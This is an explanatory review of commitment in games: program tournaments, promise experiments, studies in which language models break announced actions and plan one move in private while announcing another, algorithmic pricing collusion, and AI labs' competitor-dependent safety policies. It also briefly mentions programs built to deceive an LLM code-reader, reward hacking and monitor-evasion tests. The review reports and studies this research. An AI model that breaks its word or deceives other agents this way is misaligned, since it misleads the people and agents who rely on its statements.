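A policy can also be a neural network that learns from experience how to respond to other policies. The opponent's weights are an obvious input but hard to use, because there may be billions of them and they do not form a readable rule.

One solution is to reduce the comparison to a single number. Duclaux and colleagues describe games, introduced by Oesterheld and others in 2023, in which each policy receives only a measure of how different it is from its opponent. A player might use the rule "cooperate if the difference is below 0.1". Two players with this rule are identical, so they cooperate. If one switches to a policy that always defects, the measured difference should rise and the other will defect too. Cooperation fails if a small adjustment to the weights can turn cooperation into defection without changing the number much, because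 a player can then defect undetected.

There is less evidence on whether networks learn to cooperate when they can see each other's policies directly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 paper by Hutter as showing that transparent learners do not reach cooperative equilibria. But Hutter reports in the paper's summary that transparent learners that also anticipated each other's updates did reach mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though in Chicken they could end up with the worst outcome for both.

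Language models are another solution because they can interpret a policy written as code or prose without first training on that opponent. Glass suggests that a practical entrant in a program tournament would now send the opponent's code to an AI agent and act on the agent's summary.

### How far the results depend on the pool

A strategy's score depends on which other strategies take part. Four of the 21 programs in the 2013 tournament played at random and three always cooperated, which favoured programs that simply defected. Those defectors would have done worse if more programs had been able to recognise each other as cooperative.

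The same is true when nobody can read policies. Tit for tat became famous by winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980. *A new preprint* (2025) reports a much larger tournament with every strategy in the Axelrod library, which now has more than 250. Tit for tat did not win, and the highest-ranked strategy from Axelrod's second tournament came only 16th. Almost all of the top 15 were trained by machine learning.

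Readable policies make the problem worse, because a rival can single out a particular policy. Glass points out that no strategy can dominate when any strategy is allowed, since someone could always write another that recognises it and treats it badly. In one check, Duclaux and colleagues included such a program, DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. When they added it and a similar program to the original eight, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. Most of the rest were still at full defection when the simulation ended. Adding two more proof-based programs brought the share back to 100%.

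Rules that cooperate only with suitable opponents did well in most of these pools, but they need enough partners they can recognise, and the 2013 pool had too few. The later studies had better conditions for cooperation because the researchers chose the strategies or instructions themselves and included several kinds of conditional cooperator.

### Does better code reading remove the failure of 2013?

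Many entrants in 2013 struggled to write a working program in an unfamiliar language. Language models have probably removed this most basic obstacle, since current models can write such programs easily. They can also read an opponent's code without running it, so they avoid endless simulations and delays from opponents that waste time on purpose.

Cooperation does not require especially high accuracy if mistakes are random. Suppose each player in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with opponents it reads as conditional cooperators, and reads each opponent correctly with probability a. Two such players expect 2a each, because each cooperates with probability a. A player who switches to defection gets 3 whenever the other misreads it, or 3(1 − a) on average. Conditional cooperation is better if a is above 60%. At 88%, the best score on the strategy benchmark, conditional cooperation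 gives 1.76 and defection gives 0.36.

However, an opponent that wants to exploit the reader will look for cases the reader gets wrong, so the reader's mistakes will not be random. If a player can test different versions of a program on the same language model, it may find one that defects but consistently looks cooperative. The 12% error rate would then be a poor guide to how often the deception will work. The deceptive players in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment gained little, but this is only weakly reassuring, because they all used one model and their opponents could rely on past moves instead of reading code.

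Even if programs could read each other better, entrants would still not know which opponents to prepare for. In 2013, entrants had to choose a program before seeing the others, and many misjudged how complicated or cooperative the other programs would be. A program that passes each opponent's code to a language model can postpone part of that decision until the match, but it still needs a rule for responding to a random program, an unconditional cooperator, or another program that is waiting for its answer. None of these studies has used language models as the readers in a repeat of the 2013 contest, which had one move per match and left entrants free to deceive each other.

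## Experiments in which players announce or commit before acting

In the tournaments, players revealed a whole policy. People and AI systems more often reveal something weaker, such as a move that the rival sees imperfectly, a promise, or a statement of intent. Laboratory experiments test how well these predict what a player will do and whether rivals act on them.

### Noisy signals in the laboratory

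Theory gives conflicting predictions about how a follower responds to a slightly unreliable signal of the leader's move. The follower ignores the signal in Bagwell's pure equilibrium but usually acts on it in van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. Huck and Müller tested both predictions in 1998 with 142 participants at Humboldt University in Berlin, most of them economics undergraduates.

The game had the same structure as Bagwell's example. If both players chose S, the leader received 4.80 German marks and the follower 2.40. If both chose C, the leader received 3.20 and the follower 4.80. If the leader chose S and the follower chose C, the leader received 1.60 and the follower 0.80. If the leader chose C and the follower chose S, the leader received 6.40 and the follower 3.20.

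The leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The experimenters then wrote a signal on the outside of the envelope. In the session with 1% noise, the signal was wrong if the leader had drawn chip 100. With 10% noise, it was wrong for chips 91 to 100. The follower wrote a reply on the sealed envelope before opening it. Participants kept one role throughout and never met the same opponent twice.

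| Session | Leaders | Chose S in first round | Chose S in last round | Chose S over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, 5 rounds | 20 | 15 | 14 | 77% |
| 1% noise, 5 rounds | 20 | 13 | 19 | 83% |
| 10% noise, 5 rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 | 51% |
| 10% noise, 10 rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 | 71% |

With 10% noise, most leaders started with C, as Bagwell's equilibrium predicts, but moved towards S as they gained experience. Followers ignored a signal of S and played C in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%). Without noise, they answered S with C about 10% of the time.

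Leaders therefore kept most of their advantage. If the follower copies a signal that is right 90% of the time, the leader expects 4.48 marks from S and 3.52 from C.

The mixed equilibrium does not describe the followers well either. At 10% noise, followers in the equilibrium would answer a signal of C with S 37.5% of the time, but in the round-by-round figures they did so in only 10 of 84 cases. They had good reason to believe the signal, because it was correct in 75 of the 84 cases. In the equilibrium only half of such signals would be correct, because leaders would choose C just 10% of the time, compared with 39% in the experiment.

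In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) argue that this kind of doubt is normal because followers can rarely be sure of a leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

Huck and Müller could not reject the hypothesis that leaders in the last rounds were playing the mixed equilibrium. But there were only 20 leaders in one session and 11 in the other, so their test could have detected only a large difference.

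Leaders may also do less well when there are more options than S and C. In experimental markets where firms choose from many quantities, followers often punish leaders who exploit the first move. One follower in Huck and Müller's noise-free session did this in each of the last four rounds, at a cost of 1.60 marks per round.

Doubt about the leader's move also matters when the follower must pay to observe it. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) models two kinds of competition. A lobbying group never pays to learn how much a rival has spent, because it can work out the amount, so spending first brings no advantage. But a long jumper will pay a small fee to learn how far a rival has jumped, because the distance depends partly on luck, so jumping first keeps its full advantage.

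People may also need practice before they use a commitment well. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen (2008) studied a simple bargaining game in which players could commit to not seeing certain information, like the driver who wears a blindfold in Chicken. They learned to do this only after a substantial time. Huck and Müller's leaders also improved with experience, which someone who commits only once does not have.

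### Promises between people

Someone who makes a promise can still break it, unlike the leader in these experiments, who had already moved. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied promises in a trust game where one player decides whether to rely on another, whose action is hidden. Players could communicate beforehand, and the researchers recorded their messages, beliefs and choices. Nothing enforced the promises, so in theory they were cheap talk, but an earlier version of the paper, *Promises & Partnership*, reports that promises to perform greatly increased cooperation.

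Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, the desire to avoid the guilt people feel when they disappoint others. A promise raises the other person's expectations, so the promiser would feel guiltier about letting them down. This guilt works like the fine in Schelling's analysis, except that the penalty is psychological.

Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row promises to cooperate if Column does, and Column then moves first. Row can gain 1 by breaking the promise, so Row keeps it if the guilt would outweigh that gain. Let h be the share of promisers who would feel that much guilt. Column expects 2h − (1 − h), or 3h − 1, from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so Column does better by cooperating if more than a third of promisers would keep their promise.

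If Row is guilt-averse, Row keeps a promise partly to avoid disappointing Column, and so has less reason to keep it if Column doubts it. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that changes in expectations could not account for the effects of promises, and concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. If so, a promise can influence Row even if Column doubts it, and an outsider needs to know less about Column's beliefs to predict what Row will do.

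### Pledges to a common fund

In a public goods game, everyone benefits from contributions to a common fund, but each player would rather let others pay. Kurzban et al. (2001) found in one experiment that giving players a way to commit can increase contributions. In another, most players were willing to contribute as much as the lowest contributor in their group, or slightly more. Both results suggest that people dislike unequal outcomes, and that many will contribute if they can be sure nobody is taking advantage of them.

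A binding conditional pledge can provide that assurance. Suppose five players each have 5 tokens, and the organiser multiplies all contributions by 1.5 and shares the result equally. A player who contributes one token gets back only 0.3, losing 0.7. Now suppose all five bind themselves to match the lowest amount anyone offers. If that amount rises by one token, each player contributes one more token and gets back 1.5, gaining 0.5.

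This pledge is fragile because a single player who offers nothing reduces all contributions to zero. The players could instead pledge to contribute everything if at least three others do. If one refuses, the other four still end up with 6 each, compared with 5 if nobody contributes. But a pledge that still holds after one refusal makes refusing profitable, because the player who refuses gets 11, more than the 7.5 each would get if all five contributed.

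### Language models given an announcement

Language models need not share people's dislike of breaking promises or of unequal outcomes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games, each played once by three to five players:

| Game | Each player's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering. Otherwise 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
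| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. The expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. All split the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay at home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 for going otherwise, 0 for staying |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, but all get 0 if the total exceeds three fish per player |
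| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times all contributions |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice one's own |

The researchers assigned the models' announcements instead of letting the models choose them. They told each model in a prompt what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. They covered every combination that made a difference to the game, asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

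On average the models broke 56.6% of the announcements:

| Model | Announcements broken | Average agreement among the five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 78.3% |
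| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 69.1% |

A model that ignored its announcements completely would break them 66.7% of the time on average, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. This baseline follows from the experiment's design, which paired every possible announcement by the model with every situation it might face. Whatever the model chose would differ from its assigned announcement half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options.

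The overall figure of 56.6% is only about 10 points lower, so the announcements seem to have had little influence on most models. The main exception is Qwen3-30B, which broke fewer than half as many announcements as a model that ignored them would.

An average can also hide opposite effects. In the El Farol Bar game with three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did the opposite of what it had announced, whether that was going to the bar or staying home. A rival who knew this could have predicted its move perfectly.

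The table's last column suggests a more general way to predict a model, which is to run it on the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave the same answer all five times, even though it broke more than half its announcements. A rival able to run it would therefore have learned far more about its move than by trusting its announcement.

### Who gains when a model breaks its word

Shi and colleagues sorted the broken announcements by their effects, assuming that the other players kept theirs. A "win-win" deviation benefits the model without harming the group. A selfish one benefits the model at the group's expense, an altruistic one does the reverse, and a "sabotaging" one helps neither. When each kind was available, the models chose it at these average rates:

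| Kind of deviation | How often models chose it when available |
|---|---|
| Win-win | 72.9% |
| Selfish | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | 19.3% |

Many deviations were therefore harmless or even sensible. If a model has announced an effort of 5 in Weakest Link and another player has announced 1, sticking to 5 would give the model a payoff of −7. Lowering its effort to 1 would raise its payoff to 1 and leave everyone else's unchanged.

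The models differed widely when they could gain only by making the group worse off. In Public Goods, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke every announcement of a positive contribution, whereas Qwen3-30B kept all its announcements at every group size.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations in 20,428 cases where a model had broken its announcement. Most models usually showed little or no awareness that they had broken it, and often did not mention the announcement. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximising their payoffs without reflecting on the promise, rather than deliberately deceiving. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model may take an announcement into account without mentioning it.

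The instructions also told the models to maximise their payoff and gave them no reason to value keeping their word. The models had not made the promises themselves, and people might not feel bound by a promise handed to them on a card either. Shi and colleagues expect models that break assigned promises to break their own too, but this experiment could not test that.

### Announcements the models chose themselves

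A second experiment by some of the same researchers let the models choose what to announce. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same six games with GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Groups of five played ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing any earlier ones, and then chose its action in private. After seeing the results, it rated how much it trusted each of the others.

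How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. These are the extremes for groups made up of a single model:

| Model | Lowest share broken | Highest share broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |

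Claude's and GPT's lowest rates fit Farrell and Rabin's account of when cheap talk is believable. In Weakest Link, each player does best by matching the others' effort, so a player who plans a high effort has no reason to hide it. In Diner's Dilemma, a player who plans to order the expensive dish still wants the others to order the cheap one, and so may promise to order it too.

When models broke their announcements, they had usually planned to. In the games with the most frequent breaches, the action in the private plan differed from the announced one in more than 90% of breaches. GPT-5.2 was an exception in Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its breaches.

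These plans are text that the models wrote on request and may not reflect how they reached their decisions. The planning prompt also asked separately what the model would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

### Broken announcements and good outcomes

In Diner's Dilemma, each of the five players gets 3 if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one. But a player can gain 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost. GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick both broke almost all their announcements in this game, with opposite results. The GPT players ended up ordering the expensive dish every round and got 2 each. The Llama players announced the expensive dish but almost always ordered the cheap one, and averaged 2.99.

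Players sometimes announced their choices honestly and still got a poor outcome. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT, both models started by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their average trust rating had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. But they still weren't cooperating, and their payoff was only 2 each.

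A rival could soon have predicted what the players in all of these groups would do, mainly from their past orders. Once players make the same choice every round, an announcement, true or false, adds almost nothing to what a rival can predict from those orders.

Some models became more honest with experience. In groups made up only of Claude, the players broke all their announcements in the first round of Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. In Public Goods, Claude and GPT broke 97% to 100% of their announcements at the start and less than 10% by the end. But in Volunteer's Dilemma, the share that GPT broke rose from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth, apparently because it learned to let others volunteer.

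### One model among others

The researchers also placed a single Llama player in groups otherwise made up of GPT or Claude. In Diner's Dilemma, Llama did much worse than the others:

| Other four players | Llama's position | Llama's average payoff | Others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Announces first | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Announces first | 0.02 | 2.62 |

The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. If the other four players always ordered the expensive dish, these payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one about 31% of the time with GPT and 52% with Claude.

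Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others, which supports this explanation. Its average payoff fell to 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude. By the same calculation, it ordered the cheap dish more often in both groups.

However, Llama broke 98.4% of its own announcements when it played Diner's Dilemma with copies of itself, so it clearly did not treat them as binding. It may also be more inclined to order the cheap dish, whatever anyone announces. An experiment that hid the others' announcements from Llama would help separate these explanations.

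The payoff gaps were much smaller in other games, at most 0.45 in Public Goods and under 0.40 in Weakest Link, Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol Bar. Players lose most by trusting an announcement when the player who breaks it gains directly at their expense. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed AI systems, and newer models may behave differently.

### Adding a reward or a penalty

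Repeated play gives players a reason to keep their word. But according to Shi and colleagues, CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language models, found that cooperation based on repetition deteriorates when the other players vary. CoopEval measured cooperation, not promise-keeping. The ten-round experiment kept each group together, which should have made a good reputation more valuable, but GPT still broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of Diner's Dilemma.

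A penalty would make the announcement a commitment in Schelling's sense if it exceeded the gain from breaking the promise. With five diners, a player who has promised to order the cheap dish can gain 3.8 by breaking the promise, so the penalty must exceed 3.8 even if the other diners are sure to detect the breach. In Public Goods, a player who has pledged all 5 tokens gains 3.5 by keeping the tokens.

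Both language-model experiments left penalties for future work. The first experiment's results give some reason to expect that penalties would help, because the models often changed their action when doing so benefited them. For example, they took most of the win-win opportunities, including almost all of those in El Farol Bar.

Some broken promises were probably mistakes. In Tragedy of the Commons, models sometimes caught more fish than they had announced and pushed the total over the limit, which left everyone with nothing. In El Farol Bar, some went to the bar even though the announcements showed it would be overcrowded. A few of these choices may have been gambles that other players would break their own promises. A penalty might deter the gambles but would do less to prevent the mistakes, since the models already had a reason to avoid them.

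## Companies that respond to rivals' published rules

Companies also respond to each other's rules outside laboratory experiments. Shops use software that reacts to competitors' prices, and AI developers publish safety policies that refer to what other developers do. Observers usually see only the prices or the published text, so they have to infer how each company would respond to a change by the other.

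### Pricing software as a temporary commitment

A pricing program applies the same rule until its owner changes it. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, treat such a program as a temporary commitment. The program reacts to a competitor's price almost immediately, but its owner might revise the rule only a few times a year. Between revisions, the competitor can take the rule as fixed.

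Suppose that shops A and B sell similar products that cost almost nothing to supply. Each day a shop sells 120 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of the other shop's price. If each chooses its best price given the other's, both charge $40. They would earn most in total if both charged $60. With only these two prices to choose from, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma (A's daily profit stands first):

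| Pricing game | B charges $60 | B charges $40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $60** | $3,600, $3,600 | $2,400, $4,000 |
| **A charges $40** | $4,000, $2,400 | $3,200, $3,200 |

If A charges $40 whatever B charges, B does best to charge $40 too. If A instead installs a program that always matches B's price, B can discover this by changing its price a few times and watching A's response. B then knows it will earn $3,600 a day at $60 but only $3,200 at $40, so it raises its price.

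As with the conditional promise in the first section, A needs the program only for the half of this rule that it would rather break. If B charges $40, A wants to charge $40 anyway. But if B charges $60, A would earn $4,000 by undercutting it. B can safely raise its price because the program commits A not to undercut it.

How quickly A responds also matters. Suppose both shops charge $60 and B cuts its price to $40 for a week. B earns $4,000 a day until A matches the cut and $3,200 a day afterwards, so the cut pays only if A takes more than half the week to respond.

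A price-matching guarantee, a shop's promise to match any lower price its customers find, covers only the half of the rule that A wants to follow anyway. It can still discourage price cuts by making A's response faster. If A stayed at $60, B could raise its sales from 60 to 100 units by cutting its price to $40, but it would sell only 80 if all A's customers also paid $40. Once A's guarantee wins back more than half of that 20-unit difference, B earns less by cutting than by staying at $60. But the guarantee does not stop A from undercutting B. If both shops offer one, neither gains by cutting its price, and both can stay at $60.

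Prices can also rise when neither shop matches the other's price. Suppose the shops can charge any price, A changes its price once a week, and B's software immediately chooses whatever price is most profitable for B. Because A knows that B will partly follow a price rise, it charges $42.86, and B responds with $40.71. A then earns about $3,214 a day and B about $3,315, compared with $3,200 each when both charge $40, so following is more profitable than leading in this market. Lamba and Zhuk cite work by the economists Brown and MacKay that documents and models price differences arising from algorithmic pricing.

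### Why the low price does not last

In Lamba and Zhuk's model, two sellers get chances to revise their software at random times. At each chance, a seller can first try a few prices to learn the rival's rule, and then choose a new rule and its starting prices. With two possible prices, there are four rules: always charge the low price, always charge the high one, match the rival, or do the opposite of the rival.

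Suppose B's software always charges $40 and A can now revise its own. A earns $3,200 a day whether it chooses "always $40" or "match", because B charges $40 in either case. But when B can next revise its software, its best response to "match" is to install a matching program and start at $60, after which both earn $3,600 a day. A foresees this and chooses "match", so permanent low prices are not an equilibrium here, although they would be in an ordinary repeated game.

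Two matching programs could stay at either price, like two players who each commit to copying the other's move. In the model, the seller who revised last chooses the starting prices, which determines the price the programs keep.

Lamba and Zhuk proved that the high price is the only lasting outcome if the two sellers' combined profit when one undercuts the other is below a certain limit. In the example, that profit is $6,400 and the limit is $6,800. The limit is one seller's profit when both charge $60 plus its profit when both charge $40. The condition always holds when sales change linearly with prices, as they do here. In some other markets, there is also an equilibrium in which the sellers take turns undercutting each other.

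More prices make the analysis much harder, since there are 27 possible rules with three prices and 256 with four. Lamba and Zhuk still proved that, in every equilibrium of the kind they study, both sellers earn at least the competitive profit and at least one eventually earns roughly half the monopoly profit or more. The split may be unequal. For instance, one seller's program can keep to a particular pair of prices that favours that seller, and charge the competitive price if the rival departs from them.

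These results assume that a seller's new rule depends only on the rule the rival is using at the time. When Lamba and Zhuk let sellers consider the whole history, both collusion and conflict could last. The model also assumes that sellers can learn each other's rules at almost no cost. Learning a rule would be harder if it depended on more than the rival's current price.

### High prices without threats

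A matching program responds to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, showed that banning programs that punish competitors would not be enough for a regulator to keep prices low. In their model, a leader installs a "no-regret" algorithm, which learns from experience and, in the long run, earns on average at least as much as it would have with the best single price chosen in hindsight. The follower then looks for a profitable way to price against it.

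Suppose one customer arrives each day, will pay up to $100, and buys from the cheaper of two shops. The shops set prices in whole dollars and have no costs. The follower charges $100 on half the days and $49 on the others, chosen at random, and never reacts to the leader. If the leader charges $99, it sells on half the days and earns $49.50 a day on average. If it charges $48, it sells every day but earns only $48 a day. The leader's algorithm therefore settles on $99. The follower sells on the days it charges $49 and earns $24.50 a day on average.

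The average customer pays about $74, although ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. Neither shop punishes the other. If the follower charged $49 every day, the leader's algorithm would learn to charge $48 and take every sale. By charging $100 on half the days, the follower makes it worthwhile for the leader to keep its price high.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that whichever no-regret algorithm the leader uses, prices end up at no less than a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, as long as the follower earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Both shops share in the profits, so the leader has little reason to change its algorithm. The fractions in the proofs are small, but numerical evidence suggests that the true figure is at least 74%.

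The result depends on the algorithms both shops use. If both use certain common no-regret algorithms in this simple market, prices fall to the competitive level. A regulator who examined only the leader's program would find a reasonable learning algorithm but could not tell whether customers would pay $74 or almost nothing.

### What price data cannot separate

Some field evidence fits the idea that pricing programs respond to each other. Lamba and Zhuk cite a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that German petrol stations' margins rose after they adopted algorithmic pricing, but only if they had local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. If the software simply measured demand better, one might expect stations without competitors to gain too.

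Prices can also rise when each program ignores its competitors. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied firms that estimate demand from only their own past prices and sales. In the example of shops A and B, A loses 20 sales a day if it raises its price by $10 while B's price stays the same, but only 10 if B's price rises by $10 too. If the two prices tend to move together, A's software underestimates how many sales a price rise loses. If they always moved together, the software would estimate that each extra dollar loses one sale a day rather than two, and would charge $60, the monopoly price.

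Baek and colleagues proved that even if firms start by trying out random prices independently, their prices later become correlated because of how the firms update them. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible combinations of average starting prices lead to prices above the competitive level. Simulations based on the rental market in Greater Boston gave similar results.

The petrol study does not rule out this mechanism, because the mechanism also requires a competitor and may be strongest when both firms use such software. Stations that adopt the software may also differ from those that don't, or may adopt it when their costs or local demand are changing.

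*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) describes another way firms can settle on high prices. It studies Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price and increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and both firms happen to try only the high price while experimenting. That price then has a positive estimate while the others remain at zero, so the firms keep charging it because they have never learned that undercutting is profitable. The same process can instead keep prices at the competitive level.

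Chica and colleagues, following earlier work, call this "spurious" collusion. In "genuine" collusion, the programs reward high prices and punish cuts. The difference matters to a competitor deciding whether to cut its price, since a cut brings a lasting gain only if the rival's program does not punish it. But the two kinds look identical while both firms charge the high price. The competitor needs to predict how the rival's program would respond to a cut, and the record contains no such response, just as it contains no retaliation when a threat of retaliation succeeds.

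A price cut made for an unrelated reason, such as a data-entry error, would be better evidence of whether a rival's pricing program reacts to a competitor. If the rival's price fell within minutes and recovered when the error was corrected, the program would probably be reacting. Data on price-matching guarantees are similarly ambiguous. If prices rise after a shop introduces a guarantee, competitors may have stopped undercutting it, or the shop may have raised its posted price because its most price-conscious customers now claim the discount. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how many customers claimed the discount and what competitors would have charged without the guarantee.

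The law adds to the difficulty because, according to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, courts have read the main US competition statute as requiring an express agreement between sellers. Two shops that only watch each other's prices have not made such an agreement.

### Safety policies that mention competitors

Safety tests and delays are expensive for AI developers. If a rival sells an equally dangerous model without taking the same precautions, one developer's caution may do little to protect the public. Developers can therefore make some of their safeguards depend on what others do.

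Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as voluntary when it released version 3.0 in February. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the new version separates the safeguards Anthropic commits to whatever its competitors do from its other measures. These safeguards include at least a defined level of protection, known as ASL-3, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

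The other measures are recommendations for the whole industry. One is that developers whose models reach certain capability levels should provide a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to try to advance these recommendations but does not commit to following them unilaterally. In the previous version, it presented some of them as its own commitments.

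Anthropic also warned in that earlier version that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, and it could always revise the policy. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. It has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and provides for outside review of the company's risk reports.

### A proposal for common limits

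In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based partly on a measurable quantity, perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower figure means better predictions. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

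Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* reports that he did not specify the first limit or when it would apply.

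Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, with limits that can change over time, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

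The same post explains why OpenAI wants common standards. In September the company paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit quotes it as saying that the pause came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI had to make such decisions without knowing how strict its rivals' standards were.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's own pretraining figures, but argued that a limit based on them would have serious drawbacks. The main one is that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison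 of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. No one could have told GPT-4o and o1 apart by perplexity alone. In the terms used earlier for program games, extra reinforcement learning is close to an undetectable deviation, because it makes the developer's model more capable without changing the figure its rivals observe.

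According to IT之家, Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards can teach models to chase scores or develop unintended goals. He would rather combine several methods, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors who work inside the company. He also suggested that developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

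Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses such gains. He defends the measure by arguing that entirely new capabilities tend to appear when pretraining improves, possibly before anyone has a test for them. Capability tests on finished models would therefore fill the gap Kaplan describes but might not give the early warning Pachocki wants.

### Who could see that a rival had crossed the limit?

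OpenAI's figures are measured on its own internal code, which other developers normally cannot use as a test. Developers also split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Microsoft was an exception because it had OpenAI's permission to use the test data and splits text in the same way. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Microsoft's figure of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, which the company considers directly comparable with OpenAI's.

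A shared test would solve only part of the problem. If developers published the test, models might train on it and score better without being more capable. If they kept it secret, a trusted party would have to run it. Either way, a developer would have to show that the model it submitted was its most capable one. Cryptographic proofs can establish that a particular model produced a particular output, but they cannot show whether the developer has a better model it has not disclosed.

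The milestone for passing a limit is also open to interpretation. Developers would have to agree on what counts as a successor to present monitors and who decides whether it works. A developer that has spent heavily on its next model has a reason to conclude that the successor works. Schelling advised people making threats to avoid this kind of loophole.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, places a vaguer condition on slowing down AI development in democracies. He argues that they can safely slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and none seemed to have a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by months on general tests, yet many people still describe China as catching up. Without an agreed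 figure, the United States could always decide that its lead was still too small, so a promise to slow down once the lead was large enough might never take effect.

### Does "we will if they will" have two stable outcomes?

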